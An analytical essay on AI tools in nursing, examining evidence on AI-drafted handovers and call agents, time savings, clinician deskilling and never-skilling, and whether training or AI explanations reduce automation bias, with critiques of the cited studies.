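Surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas adopted an AI tool that rewrites their notes for the nurses who receive children in intensive care after an operation. Nurses at the hospital then compared the AI-written summaries with the surgeons' own. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports the results that two of the hospital's nurse leaders, Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, presented at a conference in October 2026.

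The team evaluated 117 summaries on nine attributes, and the AI versions did better than the surgeons' on seven. Patto said the AI summaries were thorough, useful, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent, "but not always accurate or up-to-date". A nurse can judge most of these strengths by reading the summary alone, but she has to check it against the chart, the surgeon or the child to know whether it is accurate and current. An AI summary can therefore look better than the surgeon's note while being less safe to act on.

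Patto also said that the AI version spells out abbreviations in plain English, takes longer to read and sometimes makes a nurse pause to ask whether the surgeon meant that. That pause is useful, but a nurse may not pause over a sentence that is wrong but plausible. The ratings are nurses' assessments of the text and do not measure whether the children fared better.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot of AI-written hospital-stay summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York, covering 100 general medicine admissions. Resident physicians edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A hospital that measured quality by how little people edited would have rated the less accurate drafts higher. Clinicians may also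 favour drafts that need little editing. One intensive-care physician interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* would use a summary only if it was clear and needed "minimal editing".

Missing information is harder to spot than false information, and it may include the remarks that matter most at a change of shift. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) created 203 artificial handovers and had two registered nurses label them. They tested language models on a quarter of the handovers. The best model, GPT-5.2, was good at deciding whether the speakers had covered checklist items such as allergies, with an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of the true items it finds.

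It scored only 0.41 on vague or hedged statements. It found 56% of the passages that both nurses had labelled as uncertain, and only 32% of the passages it picked out had been labelled that way by both. The two nurses seldom agreed on what counted as uncertain, which partly explains the low score. Still, Conway and colleagues give "he seems off today" as an example of a remark that a model may not reliably extract, and for the man who has gone quiet after surgery, that would be the most important sentence in the handover.

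A checklist can also mislead nurses. If the software wrongly reports that the nurses discussed an allergy, the nurse starting her shift has less reason to ask about it. Conway and colleagues consider this more serious than the opposite mistake, which usually leads only to an unnecessary question. Their test started from finished transcripts, so it did not measure transcription errors.

A nurse can easily fill a gap by asking a colleague, but only if the two still talk. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes automated handoffs at University of Michigan Health-Sparrow, where Epic's record system assembles parts of the chart for the next nurse without a conversation between the two nurses. The union, which opposes the practice, lists what a colleague might have added, such as which laboratory value to watch or that a pharmacy mistake had delayed a medicine by two hours. Some of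 this could be in the chart, but the next nurse would have to know to look for it.

*Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports* describes a tool in Singapore that helps nurse supervisors write incident reports and marks the text wherever a required fact is missing. The tool can mark only the facts that its designers knew to require, so it would not reveal that a nurse had omitted an observation nobody had anticipated.

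### When a correction takes effort

A nurse can reject a wrong pain score with a tap but may have to walk back to the patient to replace it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such extra work changes what people correct. In its randomised experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States, not nurses, checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, cites the experiment.

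Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Some participants, chosen at random, only had to flag wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra effort therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. That would still matter on a ward, because a nurse who accepts a false entry about an allergy may harm the patient, whereas looking up a correct entry usually takes only a minute.

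Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. By analogy, a nurse might notice an impossible temperature more readily than a sentence that misinterprets the patient's symptoms. Nurses would probably catch more than 31% of such misinterpretations, because they know their own field far better than these participants knew emissions accounting. However, the participants had the correct data on the same screen, and a nurse checking a summary often does not.

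Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, much as the German clinicians who saw more benefit in the wound tool accepted more of its wrong advice. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The most detailed figures on nurses come from three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University, where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, began drafting handover documents in October 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's logs from September with those from October to December. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift, to 1.2–2.5 minutes with the drafts.

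The paper's regression estimates a saving of 63 seconds per document, about half the two minutes suggested by those averages. For a nurse with six patients, that is about six minutes a shift. Across the three hospitals, which produced about 107,000 documents in October, the saving would be nearly 1,900 hours a month. Chen and colleagues give a much lower total, 474 to 981 hours, because they multiplied the time saved by the number of patients, although each patient needs several handover documents during a stay. All these totals are uncertain because there is only one month of data from before the change.

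Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, so many nurses were doing more than clicking "Confirm". But the researchers did not classify the edits or count the errors that nurses missed, so the editing rates do not show whether the unedited drafts were correct or whether the edited ones still contained mistakes.

The study also gives little reliable information on how long checking took. The reported time for review and correction is about 87% of the total time for every hospital, shift and month. Real review times would vary more than that, so the researchers probably calculated these times instead of measuring them. The total times do set an upper limit on how long checking took. On the overnight shift at Wan Fang Hospital in October, the whole process averaged 70 seconds per patient, including the wait for the draft.

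The drafts drew on nine record systems, and no nurse could search all of them in 70 seconds. A complete check would repeat the work the tool was supposed to remove. Nurses therefore have to trust much of each draft, and whether that reliance is appropriate depends on where the errors tend to be.

During testing, Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. They tightened its instructions and required nurses to review every draft, but still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs. The system now shows nurses the actual readings. This is a better safeguard than asking nurses to check drafts more carefully, because they no longer have to catch invented temperatures.

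The old form had a blank field for the nurse's recommendations. The model now drafts them, including priorities and what to monitor. A nurse who approves that section accepts a proposed judgment as well as a set of facts, and gets less practice in making such judgments.

Most of the other time measurements come from doctors or mixed groups of clinicians. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians, including nurse practitioners, in which AI scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a multi-site study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Scientific American reports that the time saved by AI note-taking ranges from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. Ward nurses record many short entries and fewer long notes, so they may save less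 typing than these groups.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians using ambient documentation at 14 emergency departments finished their notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. Patients also gave higher ratings for how well clinicians listened. A nurse receiving an admitted patient benefits from having the note hours sooner, provided it is correct. According to the same study, clinicians take on a new duty to review, edit and legally sign the drafts.

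Before the AI Now Institute published its report, an Epic spokesperson similarly told Becker's Hospital Review that the company's AI helps nurses finish documentation and messages faster and spend more time with patients. Wells and Park are sceptical of such promises. Epic's charting application is one of their three detailed cases. Susan, their composite nurse, has to interpret AI charting summaries and AI-generated orders, look for errors and suggest corrections. She never wanted an office job, but she spends much of her shift at a screen "fixing outputs".

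Susan's story and Epic's claim about speed can both be true, because a nurse can finish her charting sooner even if she now proofreads instead of typing. The time saved does not necessarily go to the patients she already has. In the study that found clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record, they also took on about one extra visit every two weeks. On a ward, managers could use the time saved to justify giving each nurse more patients, which would leave less time to check the drafts.

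### Sofiya's calls to patients

Nurses at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York (separate from the Florida hospital) used to phone patients before heart procedures such as stenting to give instructions and answer questions. In 2025, the health system's cardiac catheterisation lab gave these calls to an AI agent called Sofiya. Annapoorna Kini, the lab's director, told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or roughly nine hours a week.

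Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified at a New York City Council meeting in November 2025 that nurses must still check Sofiya's work for accuracy. Her testimony is compatible with Kini's figure of 200 hours saved, but that figure may not subtract the time spent checking. For example, if 1,000 calls would have taken nurses 12 minutes each, the gross saving would be 200 hours. Spending four minutes reading the record of each AI call would take 67 hours, and ringing back one patient in ten for 12 minutes would take another 20. The net saving would be 113 hours, which is still substantial but only a little over half of the 200.

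These numbers are invented. A hospital could save more by checking only a sample of the calls, but it would then have to accept that some patients had received wrong instructions that no nurse had seen. Even a full transcript would not show everything a nurse might have noticed on the phone, such as that a patient was short of breath or agreed to instructions without understanding them.

The timing of the check also matters. If Sofiya gave a patient the wrong advice about taking a blood thinner the night before a procedure, a nurse who read the transcript the next morning would find the error too late.

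## Whether nurses lose skills or never acquire them

Software now phones patients at Mount Sinai and drafts handover recommendations in Taipei, so nurses there get less practice at these tasks. Concern about the effect on nurses combines three claims that each need different evidence.

Deskilling is the loss of skills that experienced nurses once had. To show it, researchers would have to test nurses before their ward gets an AI tool and again, without the tool, after they have used it for months. They would also have to give the same tests to nurses on wards that never got the tool, because performance can change for other reasons.

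*Never-skilling* happens when a learner doesn't acquire a skill because a tool performed the task from the start. A student has no earlier skill level to compare with, so to measure it, researchers would randomly assign learners to train with or without the tool and then test everyone without it.

Nurses might also keep a skill but stop trusting it. To test this, a study would use simulated patients and record what nurses notice, how sure they are and whether they would call a doctor. If nurses notice as much as before but call less often, they have kept the skill but lost confidence in it.

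Research on working nurses consists mainly of interviews and surveys, which can't settle any of these claims. One small trial had nursing students work without AI after using it. The most relevant direct evidence of deskilling comes from research on doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

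In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers looked back at the colonoscopies done without AI. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of them in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. All the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

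The random assignment kept doctors from saving their hardest patients for the AI, but it could not rule out other differences between the months before and after, which is the comparison that matters here. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier, and the study had no centres without AI where such a change could be seen. The patients' age and sex do not seem to explain the fall, since the adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 shows a slightly larger effect than the 0.73 implied by the raw figures.

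Detection fell most in centres that had started with high rates. The researchers had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected and took this pattern as a sign that AI can influence even highly skilled ones. Chance could also explain the pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

Someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers' explanation is that continuous exposure to AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but retraining would be the wrong remedy.

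A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates in the table can be compared within each row but not between countries.

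| Endoscopists | Before AI | Without AI, while using it for other patients | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, at least 2,000 colonoscopies | 28.4% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Norway, more than 1,000 | 28.3% | not tested | 27.2% |
| Norway, 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | not tested | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The less experienced group's apparent gain came mostly from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. The three members with the lowest starting rates performed 44% of the group's colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 12% after it was removed. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03, or practically no change.

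The trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than its conclusion suggests. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also had not helped this group, whose rate was 26.7% while using it, so they had little reason to depend on it. Three of the experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better.

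Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right, because an effect that appears while doctors alternate between working with and without AI could fade once the tool is gone. A Japanese team led by Okumura found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls "a reassuring signal". But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* seems about right in classing evidence from a single before-and-after study, such as the Polish one, as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect.

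### What might carry over to nursing

Like the Polish doctors, a nurse in a system outage suddenly has to work without a tool she was using the day before. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a nurse who moves to a hospital without the tool and has months to readjust. Hospitals planning for outages should therefore give more weight to the Polish figures, even though the Polish study had a weaker design.

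An endoscopist and a ward nurse both look for an uncommon sign among many normal ones, and both may look less carefully when software is also monitoring for it.

But the endoscopy tool assists with the doctor's entire visual search. With an early-warning tool, nurses still take vital signs, talk to patients and help them wash, so they keep practising what Christine Tanner calls noticing. The tool takes over part of the interpreting, so any loss of skill should start there.

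Tools that draft handovers may be closer to another case Lenharo describes. A group of accountants had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system had done those tasks for them rather than helping them to look.

### What working nurses report

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, interviewed 34 nurses in China with an average of eight years' experience. They write that quick access to drug data, guidelines and specialist knowledge "effectively masked experience deficits among junior nurses". It is unclear from the word "masked" whether the junior nurses went on to learn what they looked up. A nurse who looks up a drug interaction may remember it, or she may look it up again every week. A charge nurse would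 see no difference between the two until the system went down.

Some of the nurses worried about their own use of AI. One said she turned to it unconsciously instead of thinking for herself. Another, who worked with data on chronic disease, said AI had forced her to learn analysis, whereas before she "just followed orders". Both accounts are believable, but neither nurse's skills were tested.

*Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with 14 nurses and questionnaires from 210 intensive care nurses in Egypt. The questionnaires covered decision-making and missed care, meaning necessary care that nurses omit, delay or leave unfinished. In the interviews, nurses raised concerns about overreliance. The researchers could not use the questionnaire data to test whether those concerns were justified, because every participant had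 used some AI-related tool and there was no unexposed group for comparison.

The decision-making questionnaire also measured whether nurses lean towards intuition or analysis, not whether they decide well. More intuitive nurses reported slightly less missed care, but the association was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. The study excluded nurses with less than two years in intensive care, in whom never-skilling would be easiest to see.

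Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 70% of the 152 US nurses in the survey described earlier were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, as were 77% of the doctors. These figures don't show how many nurses have lost skills, because nurses may worry about skills they still have or be unaware of those they have lost.

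### Learning with the tool from the start

The argument for never-skilling starts from how nurses acquire judgment. *From data to meaning*, an essay on clinical judgment, takes from Aristotle the idea that practical wisdom cannot be taught in the abstract. People acquire it by repeatedly perceiving and weighing particular cases. A student who sees a case but consults a device instead of weighing it misses part of that practice.

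Nurse educators describe how this could happen. A clinical assignment might require a student to interview a patient and write up what she learns. *Role reconstruction among double-qualified nursing educators in the generative AI era*, an interview study, warns that a student who lets AI write the narrative skips the patient encounter that the assignment was meant to provide. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, preceptors (nurses who supervise students on the ward) and senior nurses feared that younger colleagues would treat AI as a "standard answer" and get worse at observing patients at the bedside and handling emergencies.

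The clearest experimental support comes from programming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone on what they had learned. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a person needs when the tool is wrong. However, the study used a single task, and the engineers wanted a working program, whereas a nursing student may use the same software to study.

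That difference in purpose may matter a great deal. Dai, Gong and Ma (2026), in *Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs*, tested 65 nursing students in China on two simulated patients in virtual reality, one needing a pain assessment after surgery and the other with acute chest pain. For one patient, each student got prompts from ChatGPT that did not give answers, such as a suggestion to ask more about symptoms before setting priorities. With the prompts, students made 86.7% of the key decisions correctly, compared with 82.8% without, and finished about 47 seconds sooner.

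Those scores show how students performed with help. The effect of the order in which they received it is more relevant here. Thirty-three students had the prompts first and worked without them a week later, while the others did the reverse. The order made no significant difference, so the trial gives no sign that the prompts harmed or improved later unaided work. But one ten-minute scenario is far too little exposure to stop anyone from learning a skill. The paper also reports participants' previous use of virtual reality inconsistently, as 43.1% in the text and 28.1% in a table, which lowers confidence in the details.

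Other studies suggest that AI can teach. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education* found a moderate gain in critical thinking (0.43 standard deviations) and attributed it to structured, guided use. In *Development and effects of a scenario-based labor nursing simulation education program*, students who spent five weeks with an AI tutor scored 204 on clinical performance, while a comparison group scored 171. This result would be evidence against never-skilling only if the students were assessed without the tutor and their advantage lasted.

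Few studies follow learners for long. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, 99 medical students learned material both with AI and by traditional teaching. A month later, they retained 61% of what they had learned with AI and 36% of what they had learned by traditional teaching. This is encouraging, but the study measured knowledge, and a nurse can know the signs of sepsis and still miss them in a patient. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review, reports that several evaluations relied on learners' perceptions or short-term results. In one study it covers, a chatbot made students more interested in the subject without improving their knowledge, clinical reasoning or confidence.

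In *The association between AI dependence, AI literacy, and critical thinking ability*, Cui and Zhang (2026) surveyed 517 nursing interns in China and found that those who depended more on AI rated their own critical thinking higher, with a correlation of 0.60. They suggest that AI frees mental effort for analysis, but caution against concluding that excessive reliance helps. A simpler explanation is that interns who solve problems with AI credit themselves with the result. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the interns without AI, which the study did not do.

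It is also unclear how much practice students are giving up. In *AI Use, Perceptions, and Perceived Impact Among Nursing Students*, 234 of 279 students used AI, but mainly to look things up. Students who use it as a reference book may lose little practice. Hartin and Baretta also found a gap in teaching, because the papers they reviewed did not explicitly acknowledge that tools such as sepsis alerts already influence decisions on the wards where students will work.

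### Skill without confidence

In the opinion column *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason argue that AI tools are wrong just often enough to erode nurses' confidence. Both teach at the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, and they base their argument on anecdotes. In one, an algorithm flags a patient as high-risk after surgery, but a nurse with 15 years of experience can see that the patient is improving. Nogueira and Gleason ask whether the nurse should trust the algorithm or her own judgment, but they do not say what she did.

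Its other main story shows the opposite. Maria, a home health nurse, hurried to a patient whose weight and blood pressure had set off an alert, and found him happy after a weekend of eating his daughter's dumplings. After three false alarms in a month, she began to delay responding to alerts. She had lost faith in the machine rather than in herself, which is alert fatigue. Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart, who objected to sepsis alerts, did not lack confidence either.

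The claim is still plausible for other nurses. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the journalist Claudia Tanner (2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying of clinicians that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Discomfort does not prove that clinicians have lost skill, but it can still hurt patients. A nurse who notices that a patient has gone quiet, but waits for the score to confirm it before calling the rapid response team, has the skill but still makes the omission error.

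AI can also raise nurses' confidence. One nurse Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that having AI to turn to made her more confident at work. If that confidence depends on the tool, it will disappear in an outage, when she needs it to work without AI.

### Which skills nurses must keep

Nobody needs to preserve every skill. At the summit Claudia Tanner covered, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery. According to *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article about physicians, AI may also take over repetitive work such as documentation and scheduling. In nursing, that could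 free time for bedside practice, provided managers don't fill the time with more patients.

Chehade's example works because the new technique eventually became able to handle its own failures. By the same reasoning, nurses can reasonably lose a skill if something else will do the job when the tool fails, but they need to keep it if a patient could be harmed before help arrives or the system returns. The table applies this rule to several tools.

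| What fails | What the nurse must still be able to do | How soon the patient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning score | See that a patient is getting worse and decide whether to call for help | At once |
| Monitor or wearable sensor | Count breaths, feel a pulse and take blood pressure by hand | Within minutes |
| Automated dose calculation | Work out a dose or infusion rate on paper | Before the next dose |
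| Drafted handover | Tell a colleague what matters about each patient | By the end of the shift |
| Drafted patient leaflet | Explain the essentials in conversation | Usually by discharge |

A hospital could manage without nurses who can write a polished leaflet from scratch, but it needs nurses who can recognise deterioration, and not only during outages. When data are missing, a tool's score may stay reassuringly low, which is harder to notice than a blank screen. Only someone who has examined the patient has grounds to doubt the score. Tools that rely on nurses' observations could also get worse if nurses lost the ability to recognise deterioration.

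### Practice without AI and delayed access

Hospitals have begun to respond, mostly with doctors in mind. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that they are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. There is little evidence that these measures work. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

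Regular practice without the tool may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish doctors continued to perform colonoscopies without AI throughout the study period, yet detection fell in those procedures. It might have fallen further if they had done no unaided work, but a hospital that only switches off the early-warning score one day a week shouldn't assume that its nurses are keeping their skills. It would need to check what they missed on those days and tell them.

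The evidence for delaying trainees' access to AI is equally uncertain. The less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI in the trial, and they showed no significant loss afterwards. No comparison group used AI from the first day, so the trial cannot show that the delay protected them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI from the beginning did better in later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result.

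The quickest safeguard for a nurse on the ward is to form her own view before looking at the tool's output. Nurses in the Chinese interviews described this habit, which Zhang and colleagues call "think first, consult second". It keeps the nurse weighing evidence every shift, but it is hard to follow when the screen shows the score beside the patient's name. The interviews do not show whether nurses who report the habit keep their skills better.

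Schools can detect never-skilling with oral and in-person examinations, which many of the papers that Hartin and Baretta reviewed recommend to stop students from cheating with AI. These examinations would show, before a student qualifies, whether she can assess a patient unaided, although they would not by themselves teach her to do so.

A hospital could test delayed access on its own new graduates. It would randomly assign some to see early-warning scores from their first day and the rest to see them only after six months, then test everyone on the same simulated patients without scores. Withholding a useful warning from the bedside nurse could endanger real patients, so the charge nurse would have to see every score and step in when one was high. The new nurse would record her own assessment first, which would also give the hospital a running measure of her developing judgment.

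## What reduces over-reliance: training, explanations and tool design

Nurses who record their own assessment before seeing a tool's score stay in practice and may be harder to mislead. Hospitals can also reduce over-reliance by training nurses or by buying tools that explain their output, hide doubtful predictions or leave out recommendations. Any of these measures can appear effective if researchers count only how often people reject wrong advice, because a nurse who ignored the tool altogether would reject all of it. A useful remedy must reduce errors from wrong advice while preserving most of the benefit of correct advice.

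### Training

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan, 2026) concludes that AI education makes nurses' decisions faster and more accurate. Of the 34 publications it reviews, only three were original empirical studies. One was a study protocol, and the rest were reviews, overviews and other scholarly papers. It does not describe any of the three empirical studies as testing what nurses decided when an AI tool was wrong.

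At least one of the three studies used AI in a virtual-reality simulation to train staff from different professions to communicate, and didn't teach nurses about AI. Such a study can show whether software teaches well, but not whether nurses learned to question software. Speed is also a poor measure of whether they learned this, because the fastest response to a false sepsis alert is to start the protocol without examining the patient.

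A wider search found little more. In *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026) found 13 relevant studies up to mid-2024, six of them reviews. One of the other seven surveyed 81 intensive care nurses about a computerised order-entry system, which need not involve AI.

The available evidence about behaviour comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six suggestions contained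 deliberate errors.

Doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

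The Pakistani trial found a lot of automation bias among doctors who had taken a fairly long course that covered critical evaluation. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation, since all of them had training. A hospital that gave 1,000 nurses the Pakistani course would pay for 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of one nurse's full-time work.

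Some earlier results suggest that practice on a tool's known failures may work better than lectures, though there seems to be no experiment that compares the two in nurses. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment knew in general that the alerts were sometimes wrong, but they still missed most of the dangers the system failed to flag. The radiologists who read mammograms with a supposed AI product first saw ten correct suggestions, which the researchers included to make the system credible. A vendor's demonstration that shows only successes could have the same effect on nurses.

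In a rehearsal, nurses would judge cases from a joint activity test and then learn what happened to each patient. For a sepsis tool, the cases where it fails might include a breathless woman who has just walked back from the bathroom and a quiet man with a low score after surgery. The session would also need cases where the tool was right and the nurse's first impression was wrong, or it would just teach nurses to distrust the tool. To check whether the training worked, the hospital would have to test nurses on failures they hadn't rehearsed.

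Clinical training may protect nurses more than lessons about AI. In the German wound study, the certificate holders who accepted less of the wrong advice had learned about wounds, not algorithms. Someone who knows what macerated skin looks like is probably better able to reject a wrong label than someone who knows how the software works.

### Explanations

An explanation should reduce over-reliance by giving the nurse something to check. If a sepsis alert cites a fast pulse, she can remember that the patient has just been walking. But an explanation also gives her reasons to accept the tool's answer, so it can persuade her when the answer is wrong. It can also have no effect, as in the Ohio State experiment, where annotations did not counter misleading predictions.

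*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did test it, with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and the results given in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

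The laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the spot in each one was melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
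|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare answer, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it would do net harm if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Most alerts from Epic's sepsis model are false, so if nurses reacted as these laypeople did, adding a persuasive explanation to each alert would do more harm than good.

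People also found vague explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious tone might have done less harm.

The physicians had a harder task, which was to type in their own diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they were resilient to it.

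That conclusion seems too strong, because physicians who are wrong almost nine times out of ten have very little accuracy to lose. A doctor could show automation bias by dropping her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, and her score would stay the same.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that they were more often "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but a student who ignored the AI but got the same cases wrong would also count as deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, makes the more careful claim that the effect fades with clinical training, "though not completely".

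The explanations did help the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The same effect could help nurses even if their first judgments were no better, because a nurse who knows she is unsure is more likely to ask a colleague.

### A study in which explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In their experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step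 reasoning.

The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI about 30% of the time with the reasoning, 63 to 80% with the list, and 25 to 31% with the bare diagnosis. So they were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the reasoning than with no explanation, and much worse with the list, perhaps because five options look like a complete set.

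Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare answer (75%). Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the AI was right. The effect was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where format could matter most.

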